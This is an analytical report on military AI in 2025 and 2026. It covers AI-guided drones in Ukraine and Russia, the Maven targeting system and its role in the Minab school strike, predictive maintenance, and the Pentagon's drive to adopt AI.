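Ukrainian brigades may be shorter of drones than of money. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2025) reported estimates that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. At a 15 percent hit rate, 2,500 drones would yield 375 hits. At the CSIS rate of 75 percent, 400 guided drones would yield 300, so guidance would nearly make up for the shortage.

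### Longer range and more autonomy in 2026

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on "middle-strike" drones, which are fixed-wing aircraft that reach supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, and in the spring of 2026 they began relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys.

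One of these drones is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It costs about $5,000 and carries 5 kilograms of explosives over 200 kilometers (Udinmwen, *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon*, 2026). Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September 2026, according to figures from the defense publication Janes cited in 24 Канал's *ВСУ массированно запускают милдстрайк Hornet по россиянам*. That equals the entire 2024 purchase of AI-enhanced drones. But most of the Hornets followed a preprogrammed route and operators steered some directly, so the launch total does not show how many hits were AI-guided.

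On the longest flights, software has handled the navigation, while people have mostly guided the drone to its target. Some of the drones that Ukraine sends deep into Russia can navigate without GPS along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. When CSIS studied the Lyutyi, the drone reportedly behind up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, an operator still handled most of the final approach.

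Ukrainian companies have also automated more of the work of air defense. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (2026), a republished New York Times report by Maria Varenikova, describes a test she watched of an interceptor drone made by SkyFall. The software spotted a decoy Shahed drone long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew closer, ordered the interceptor to follow the decoy and pressed a button for the final attack. SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall, so pilots still flew nearly all of these missions by hand. Fedorov said that another company, MaXon, had automated 95 percent of the interception process. The remaining 5 percent includes choosing the target and authorizing the attack.

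SkyFall has also been quietly testing software that recognizes people. In the same exercise, employees walked around a forest clearing posing as Russian soldiers. The system found one of them, locked on and waited for the pilot to order a strike or call it off. Company officials and commanders insist on this human confirmation. Varenikova describes it as an ethical limit, no longer a technological one, so an army short of pilots will be tempted to relax it.

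Autonomy has advanced more slowly in ground robots. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry. As The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) points out, an unmanned attack is not necessarily autonomous, and people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar attack in December 2024. CSIS wrote in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to put autonomous navigation into ground vehicles. By December 2026 a Ukrainian brigade had tried such a system on a combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

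### Where guidance fails

Fog, rain, snow and darkness can blind the ordinary and infrared cameras that these drones use for guidance, and harsh weather can break the sensors. Even sophisticated systems have trouble in dense city streets. The VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h and ZIR those moving at up to 64 km/h, so a driver on a good road might be able to go too fast for either to hit.

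Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. CSIS is inconsistent about how well AI deals with them. It says the software can recognize decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles for recognition algorithms. Both are probably true at different times. A model learns to spot the decoys in its training data, the enemy builds new ones, and the model becomes less accurate until somebody retrains it.

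Guided drones are also imprecise. Operators talk about a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armor is thin. The VGI-9 may disable a tank without destroying it.

Mistaken identity is more serious, because hitting the wrong target is worse than missing. Telling friendly soldiers from enemy ones remained a major challenge in June 2026, according to Varenikova. ZIR can recognize a minivan, but not who is inside it. With terminal guidance, the pilot is supposed to settle such questions before locking on. The weapon is effective because it can reach the target without a radio link, but once the link is gone, the pilot cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up next to the target.

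### How quickly Russia caught up

The 2025 study gave an optimistic view of Ukraine's chances of staying ahead. It argued that Russia could copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption would make the software hard to reproduce. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt this. Russian engineers could build similar software from open models and commercial electronics, as the Ukrainians had, without breaking the encryption.

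The Molniya began as a volunteer garage project, built from foam and plywood. It first appeared in battle in May 2024, and the Russian government then paid for mass production. The basic model cost about $300. Every version now in mass production has simple AI functions. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying it. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, an older attack drone that costs around $50,000.

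Russia has probably gone further than Ukraine with the V2U, the drone that can reportedly choose its own targets. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems, which suggests that operators still had some control. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. Unless they were attacking only preset locations, they must have been finding targets by themselves. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

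Bondar's evidence that V2Us also cooperate is weaker. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked together. She takes this as a sign of group decision-making and suggests that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, though she says this cannot be confirmed. But the incident happened before Ukraine recovered the versions with modems, so an operator may have been involved.

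Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, said at the CSIS event that each side copies the other's successful designs and that development now takes weeks or at most several months. This looks much like an arms race. Russia fielded useful AI weapons without competing to build the most advanced AI models, which supports the claim that an army can gain a lot without AGI. But Ukraine's lead did not last. Export controls did little to protect it, since more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones came from American companies. An army may need to adopt this kind of AI just to keep up.

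### Separating AI from drones

Ukrainian crews made 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, and drones accounted for four out of five Russian targets destroyed or damaged that year, according to official Ukrainian figures in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). Fedorov said the share rose above 90 percent in 2026, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Fedorov* (2026).

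By March 2025, drones had replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties, Breaking Defense noted, though fewer than one in a hundred was known to have AI guidance. These results came from very large numbers of cheap drones, each carrying a camera and a bomb and flown by a person, rather than from AI.

The totals cannot show how much AI has added since then. *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If pilots had used them all, they would have scored 360,000 hits at the old 15 percent hit rate and 1.8 million at 75 percent. The confirmed number of hits is between these figures, but it includes strikes by reusable bomber drones, and nobody knows how many of the FPV drones were still in storage.

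Some FPV drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a thin fiber-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and a better picture than radio does. Manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometers, although the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry. In some Russian units, 30 to 50 percent of FPV drones use cable, compared with about 15 percent in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Comparing AI guidance only with jammed radio drones therefore exaggerates its value. A cable also lets the pilot watch until impact and turn the drone away.

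Terminal guidance has not decided the war, which was still going on in December 2026. Axe thinks that middle-strike drones may still decide it, because an army that cannot move fuel and ammunition cannot fight for long. That is plausible, but Russia can attack Ukrainian supply routes in the same way, and a cheaper hit changes the outcome only if the enemy neither matches it nor protects itself.

### Would it work over Taiwan?

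American strategists are mostly interested in a war with China, where much of the Ukrainian experience might not apply. An ordinary FPV drone flies 5 to 15 kilometers, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. A Hornet could cross it, but its 5 kilograms of explosives, enough to wreck a fuel truck, would do far less damage to a warship. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images would have few features to match over open water.

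Drone parts would also be hard to get. Ukraine has had to cope with a Chinese ban on sales of important parts, and China would hardly sell them to an enemy it was fighting directly.

Some of Ukraine's experience should carry over to a war over Taiwan. Both sides would jam heavily, so weapons that can finish an attack without a radio link would be useful. Defenders on a beach would be within FPV range of the troops coming ashore, and a landing craft against the sea is easier to track than a truck among trees. Recognizing Chinese equipment would be harder. CSIS warns that countries without Ukraine's battlefield footage must build their image collections well in advance. Taiwan and the United States would have to do so in peacetime, from pictures of Chinese vehicles on parade or on exercise, before anyone has seen how China would disguise them in a war.

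## Software that finds and ranks targets

A guided drone can hit a truck, but somebody first has to find the truck and decide to attack it. The main American software for doing this on a large scale is the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven, the program behind it, in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Satellites create the same problem. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its pictures, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

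### From sensor to strike

Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel. A drone films it, a satellite photographs the road and an antenna picks up its radio signals. Maven collects such data in one place. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model searches the images for objects it has learned to recognize, draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it. An analyst then checks the label. The launcher appears on a map along with friendly forces and whatever the military has recorded about civilians nearby.

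If an officer selects the launcher as a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack it and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen. Drones or satellites film the result, so the staff can decide whether to attack again.

Much of the time saved probably comes from gathering data faster. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled in 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis. That is an upper limit based on one man's rough estimate, but software that gathers data faster could speed up targeting even if it recognized objects less well than people do.

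In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved a great deal since then. It also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

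### What a language model adds

Computer vision analyzes images, but much intelligence is text. In late 2024 Palantir began connecting its military software to Claude, Anthropic's language model. An officer can now question the system in ordinary English. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Claude scans and summarizes relevant documents. A former Maven technology chief said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and suggest what an enemy intends.

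*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders use the combined system to list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. It says the system can also review damage reports after an attack and produce a new list within minutes.

An anonymous American intelligence official claimed that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without giving any measurements to support it. An officer who reads a language model's summary of a document may never open the document itself, and so may miss a caveat that the model left out.

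The US government disclosed in a legal brief that Maven used Elon Musk's Grok as well as Claude in operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. The Pentagon decided in 2026 to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the model's use.

Ukraine divides this kind of work among several programs. Delta, the best known, is a shared digital map that soldiers can open on ordinary laptops and tablets, whereas Maven's language models run on classified networks. Delta and two similar programs, GisArta and Kropyva, combine sensor data, let soldiers search it and recommend actions, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

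### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army formation that practices targeting in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the Iraq war that began in 2003. Many consider that cell the most efficient in American military history. It drew on more than 2,000 staff, while the corps had about 20 people in its cell.

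Probasco wanted to explain how the army and its contractors had built the software, not to test it. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, minutes from detection to firing, or the share of attacks that hit the right target. It gives no figures for either cell on any of these measures and cites no source for the comparison.

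The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. The 20 were all members of the corps's cell, but the 2,000 could include people elsewhere who prepared data for the Iraq cell. The corps also had help from at least 21 companies that took part in developing the software, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. The Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets.

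Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference in the study is in the number of staff.

Maven probably saves a great deal of labor, since people used to copy detections by hand among eight or nine systems, and software does that kind of work well. Soldiers at first doubted that AI would help artillery, but changed their minds after using it. Operators still switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. But the public cannot know whether a cell of 20 people picks more wrong targets than one backed by 2,000.

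### The first large test

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was the first large test of this kind of targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

These totals do not show how many targets Maven found. The United States had been compiling its target list for decades, and Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, so many of the first day's targets might have been on the list without any AI. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Maven may have contributed more by quickly matching weapons to targets and by suggesting new targets once the planned ones were gone.

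By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran had not given in. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects adoption to win wars, because better targeting makes each day of bombing more productive, but a government still has to know what bombing can achieve.

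### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. O'Connor reports that 120 children were killed.

The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. According to The Decoder, an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

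A later check should have caught the mistake. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* explains that intelligence officers are supposed to verify the agency's data against newer imagery when it is old. The Pentagon's software for developing targets also displayed alerts about outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

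Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation later told Bloomberg that it found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) adds that the military had reduced the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

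The evidence for outdated intelligence is strong, because satellite images show that the site had changed years earlier. The claim that warnings were ignored rests on anonymous sources, though their account is specific. Over-reliance on AI is the hardest cause to establish, since outsiders do not know what Maven displayed about the school or how carefully anyone examined it. An officer who trusted the same wrong entry in a printed list would have made the same mistake.

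Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI. They thought the base was a planned target that reviewers would have checked again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti thought AI would probably not have made this error, because it could have compared old and new images or found the school in an internet search. Nobody has established whether a reviewer asked for such a comparison.

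That account dates from March. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because people could have left a wrong entry in a database and software could then have turned it into a recommendation that other people approved.

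Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. Over-reliance on the software is still possible in both accounts, because automation bias affects the person who makes the final decision. Amodei's answer also suggests that a company may be unable to find out what its model did on a customer's classified network.

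As of November 26, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Officials had given the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). A United Nations mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

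### Minutes per target

Minab points to a weakness in fast targeting. If software speeds up listing targets but not checking them, reviewers have less time for each target, and wrong entries reach the strike stage sooner. If *R* reviewers each work *m* minutes a day and share *N* targets a day, each target gets *Rm/N* person-minutes of review.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe actual American staffing. They assume that each reviewer spends 12 hours a day, or 720 minutes, only checking targets. The last row assumes a 12-hour day at 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target, a goal that Probasco attributes to army leaders.

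| Targets per day | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 500 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 min | 720 min | 3,600 min |
| 1,000 | 14.4 min | 72 min | 360 min |
| 12,000 | 1.2 min | 6 min | 30 min |

Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes, enough to find a recent image, compare it with an old one and search public records for the building. Twenty reviewers can check 480 targets a day, so they can check every target on a list of 400 but miss 520 on a list of 1,000. If one record in 200 is out of date and only a proper check reveals it, the staff approve no outdated targets on the shorter list and an average of 2.6 a day on the longer one. Errors can therefore rise much faster than strikes once the reviewers run out of time. At the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, properly checking every target would take 500 reviewers, which would cancel much of the saving in staff.

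If the same 20 reviewers started 30 days before a war, they would have more than seven hours for each of 1,000 fixed targets. The pace of the first day is therefore a poor excuse for the Minab strike, because the building had looked like a school for years. Reviewers don't have this extra time for launchers and other targets that appear during the fighting.

Software could also speed up the checking. If automatic image comparison cut a proper check to 10 minutes, 20 reviewers could handle 1,440 targets a day. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. That may be changing. Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that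 Palantir has made civilian protection part of its sales pitch. But an AI check that uses the same outdated database will repeat the error.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the question of review time before the Iran war did. Its army used Gospel, which mainly proposed buildings to attack, and Lavender, which helped identify suspected fighters. According to early reports, officers had only seconds to decide on each target Lavender suggested, which would have made human approval largely a formality. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. But they address the dispute only in a footnote that cites one press report, so it is far from settled. More reviewers or fewer targets would help if officers were rushing, but extra time would help less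 if commanders had knowingly accepted a certain share of wrong names, because reviewers would still be applying the same rule.

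## Logistics, staff work and the American effort to field AI at scale

Far more people in an armed force fix engines, order parts or write reports than choose targets, and existing AI could help with this work too. The Pentagon was spending nearly $90 billion a year to maintain its weapons, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Saving 1 percent of that would pay for 1.8 million FPV drones at $500 each.

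### Forecasting which part will fail

The Air Force's official tool for predictive maintenance is PANDA, short for Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. It forecasts failures in two ways, according to the U.S. Air Force's *PANDA*. The first uses records of past failures. For example, if a certain fuel pump has usually lasted about 1,000 flight hours, the software can warn a crew when a pump approaches that age. The second uses sensors on the aircraft and raises an alert when the readings suggest a part is wearing out.

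A crew that gets a warning can replace the pump while the aircraft is already in the hangar. Supply staff can send a spare ahead of time, and planners can pick the aircraft least likely to break down on a deployment.

A crew should replace a part early when the expected loss from leaving it in place exceeds the loss from replacing it. Suppose an unexpected failure grounds an aircraft for 10 days, while a planned replacement takes one. If the chance of failure before the next planned stop is *p*, leaving the part in place grounds the aircraft for 10*p* days on average, so replacing it early saves time whenever *p* is above 10 percent. But nine in ten of the parts that crews remove at that threshold would have lasted until the next stop. Predictive maintenance can therefore keep more aircraft flying while using up spare parts faster.

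PANDA's best-known result comes from the B-1 bomber. Lt. Col. Michael Lasher, of the office that runs PANDA, said its forecasts had brought "a complete elimination of unscheduled breaks" and cut unscheduled maintenance hours on the systems concerned by 51 percent, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record* (2023). These figures are hard to reconcile, because if nothing broke unexpectedly, it is unclear what took up the remaining unscheduled hours. They also cover only some of the bomber's systems and exclude any extra scheduled work. By then PANDA had spread to 16 types of aircraft and produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*, but that total does not show how many were right.

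Official evaluations of predictive maintenance are limited. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts and generally had no metrics for judging the results. Officials could give examples, including accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters that forecasts might have prevented. Seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open in January 2026. The Navy had adopted measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour, but GAO was still waiting for the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps to set theirs.

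Most of the Air Force's AI projects for maintenance and supply were still experiments or market research in the summer of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Forecasting software already helps maintain the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and the B-52 bomber is due to get AI maintenance tools within a year. The Air Force has decades of B-52 records, but the colonel in charge of bombers said that turning them into reliable forecasts was "super easy to say and very difficult to do in practice".

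### Spare parts and paperwork

The Pentagon has built a supply tool called Monument that calculates what is keeping weapons out of service, so that officials can say which few parts would raise readiness and by how much. Luckenbaugh (2026) reported in *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* that Patrick Kelleher, the official responsible for materiel readiness, hopes this will help maintenance compete for money. A second tool, still in development, will look for companies that can make the parts. But Kelleher also said that the Pentagon's depots lack the workers for repairs already planned, and that there is no short-term fix. At a depot short of workers, a better forecast may only show sooner which repairs will be late.

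For paperwork, AI usually turns documents into a draft or a summary. Engineers for the KC-46 tanker use it to review airworthiness documents and flag anything abnormal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could take five hours to draft a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official said a short-staffed team had used AI to write its best report in five years. Rogelberg (2026) cautioned in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that the quality of the work remains unproven.

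Even if Michael's estimate is right, the total saving would be modest. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours, or the work of about 137 full-time employees in a workforce of around three million. AI would have to save time on many other kinds of paperwork to matter much. Congress also relies on these reports to oversee the Pentagon, and an error that staff miss in five hours of work could mislead lawmakers.

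### The January 2026 strategy

In a memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth set out a plan to spread AI through the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and turn it into an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The memo repeatedly describes military AI as a race to put AI to use faster than an enemy can, but it never mentions AGI. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" lead the effort.

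| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Build better simulations of war against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
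| Project Grant | Move deterrence from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff the leading American AI models, at every level of classification |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out a standard way to build and deploy AI agents for office work |

Some of these aims are clearer than others. Engineers might rewrite a jammer's software within hours of learning how an enemy radio works, but they could not build a new missile that fast. Project Grant's aim is unclear. Each project has one leader, reports monthly to the deputy secretary, and had six months to demonstrate something with real users. Every service and command also had to name at least three projects of its own to follow them.

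The memo orders the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. At the pace AI improved in 2026, a year-old model can be far behind. But 30 days leaves little time to learn where a new model fails, and staff who have learned one model's weaknesses soon have to learn another's.

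The memo also calls for treating cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define "alignment", which might mean agreement among Pentagon offices or, as AI researchers use the word, making AI do what people intend.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the project that has reached the most people. It gives Pentagon staff military versions of commercial AI models and opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Michael said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools that month and 1.5 million by June 2026. The platform had 1.7 million users by the end of August (Fortune, 2026) and more than 2 million in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

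That is about two-thirds of the workforce, which is fast adoption for such a large organization. The 1,775 percent increase that officials reported in June is less informative because it starts from the month the platform opened, so it largely reflects people getting access. The weekly count is better evidence of continuing use, but it doesn't show what people used the models for, so an officer who shortens one email counts the same as one who plans a supply route. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had also created 100,000 AI agents on the platform by April, but nobody has published how many of them do useful work.

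Adding a new supplier took much longer than 30 days. OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that its model would join the platform. In June the company expected a debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was 203 days after the announcement. Security approval can therefore take months, even for unclassified work on a project the defense secretary backs. Updating a model from a company already on the platform should be quicker, so the 30-day goal may still be within reach.

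### Why pilots fail to spread

If the Air Force wants to expand a maintenance program that works well at one air base to fifty bases, it needs repair records, sensor readings and supply data. Different offices keep these in different systems, many of them old. In *The Case for Caution* (2025), former Pentagon official Morgan Plummer complains of 1970s-era mainframes and separate service networks, and thinks Congress should pay to replace them before the armed forces reorganize around AI. To speed up data sharing, Hegseth's memo requires any office that refuses a CDAO data request to justify the refusal within seven days. However, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* warns that sharing data more widely gives spies more places to steal it.

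The program also needs an authorization to operate, a formal decision that software is secure enough to run on a particular network. If the official responsible for another network does not accept the first approval, the review starts again. The memo orders offices to accept one another's approvals more quickly. It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive only requirements not set by law. Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that managers must meet both the 30-day rule and the binding requirements of the 2026 defense authorization act.

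A pilot can run on a small experimental budget, but expanding it to fifty bases requires a regular place in the Pentagon's slow budget process. Plummer wants funding that lasts several years, so that a project does not stall when its sponsor moves to another job. The bases also need people who know how to use the program. Rogelberg describes a Brookings Institution study of federal agencies, which found that staff shortages, risk aversion and low trust in AI had slowed adoption. Employees at agencies with little money for training were often frustrated and not equipped to experiment.

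The remaining barrier is the CDAO's rank within the Pentagon. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office, which had reported to its top leaders, into the research and engineering department. Radha Iyengar Plumb, who once ran the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, co-author of the *Foreign Affairs* case for adoption, objected in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They thought the move would lead the armed forces to see AI as still an experiment and would add bureaucracy to an organization already struggling to get beyond promising pilots. As a counterexample, they cited a program to connect military operations centers, in which soldiers and engineers worked together under the CDAO. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and spread worldwide six months later.

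Plumb was obviously attached to her old office, and the growth of GenAI.mil since then suggests that the office's lower rank did not stop adoption. But a chatbot is easier to adopt than maintenance software, because a person can open it in a browser and paste in a document without connecting it to anything. Maintenance software has to overcome every barrier described above, and the Air Force was still mostly experimenting with it a year after the two wrote.

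### Autonomous Warfare Command

The new command that Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026, is meant to remove similar barriers for drones. He said it would "fuse procurement with operations", so that the people who fight with drones work directly with the engineers who design them. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. According to Vincent, the November 30 memo gives the following timetable.

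| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on career fields in robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers |
| January 7, 2027 | Nominate a commander, who will be a four-star officer |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who developed unmanned systems. Hegseth chose the name because English longbows defeated a larger French army at Agincourt in 1415, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

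The command's powers are still undecided. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", or powers, including over acquisition, that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Congress would have to pass a law to create the command, although the memo says the defense secretary could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Vincent's reporting on the speech and memo mentions no budget.

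It is also unclear how the command will fit with the organizations that already work on drones. Replicator, a Biden administration drone program, grew into the Defense Autonomy Warfare Group in 2025, which became a joint task force in 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy*). Task Force Easy, which began under that group, works on small attack drones and leads part of Swarm Forge. Each service will also set up its own component of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single commander might end the duplication or might add another step to drone approvals. Task Force Easy's commander, Col. Michael Penn, said in October that American forces were still slower than their enemies at adapting new technology.

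### Speed, accidents and the testing office

Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which advocates military restraint, have the opposite complaint to Horowitz's. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, they argue that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it deploys a technology, not by whether the technology is reliable. This is slightly unfair, because the January memo also calls for metrics of "mission impact". But the memo includes no measure of how often a system fails, and it lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate.

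Trials of drone boats have led to accidents. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one autonomous boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, another hit its side, jumped over the deck and crashed back into the water, Jeans reported for Reuters. Weeks earlier, a vessel towing a support boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized it, throwing the captain overboard. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment. A source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software, according to Marine Link. Congress had just voted nearly $5 billion for autonomous vessels, according to The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology*.

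Trials are meant to find faults, so accidents in them are not in themselves a reason to slow down. Plummer describes another useful failure, in which an autonomous weapon's sensors failed to detect marines who approached it hidden in a cardboard box. The January memo relies on this kind of learning and calls for units to try AI in the field and send feedback within days.

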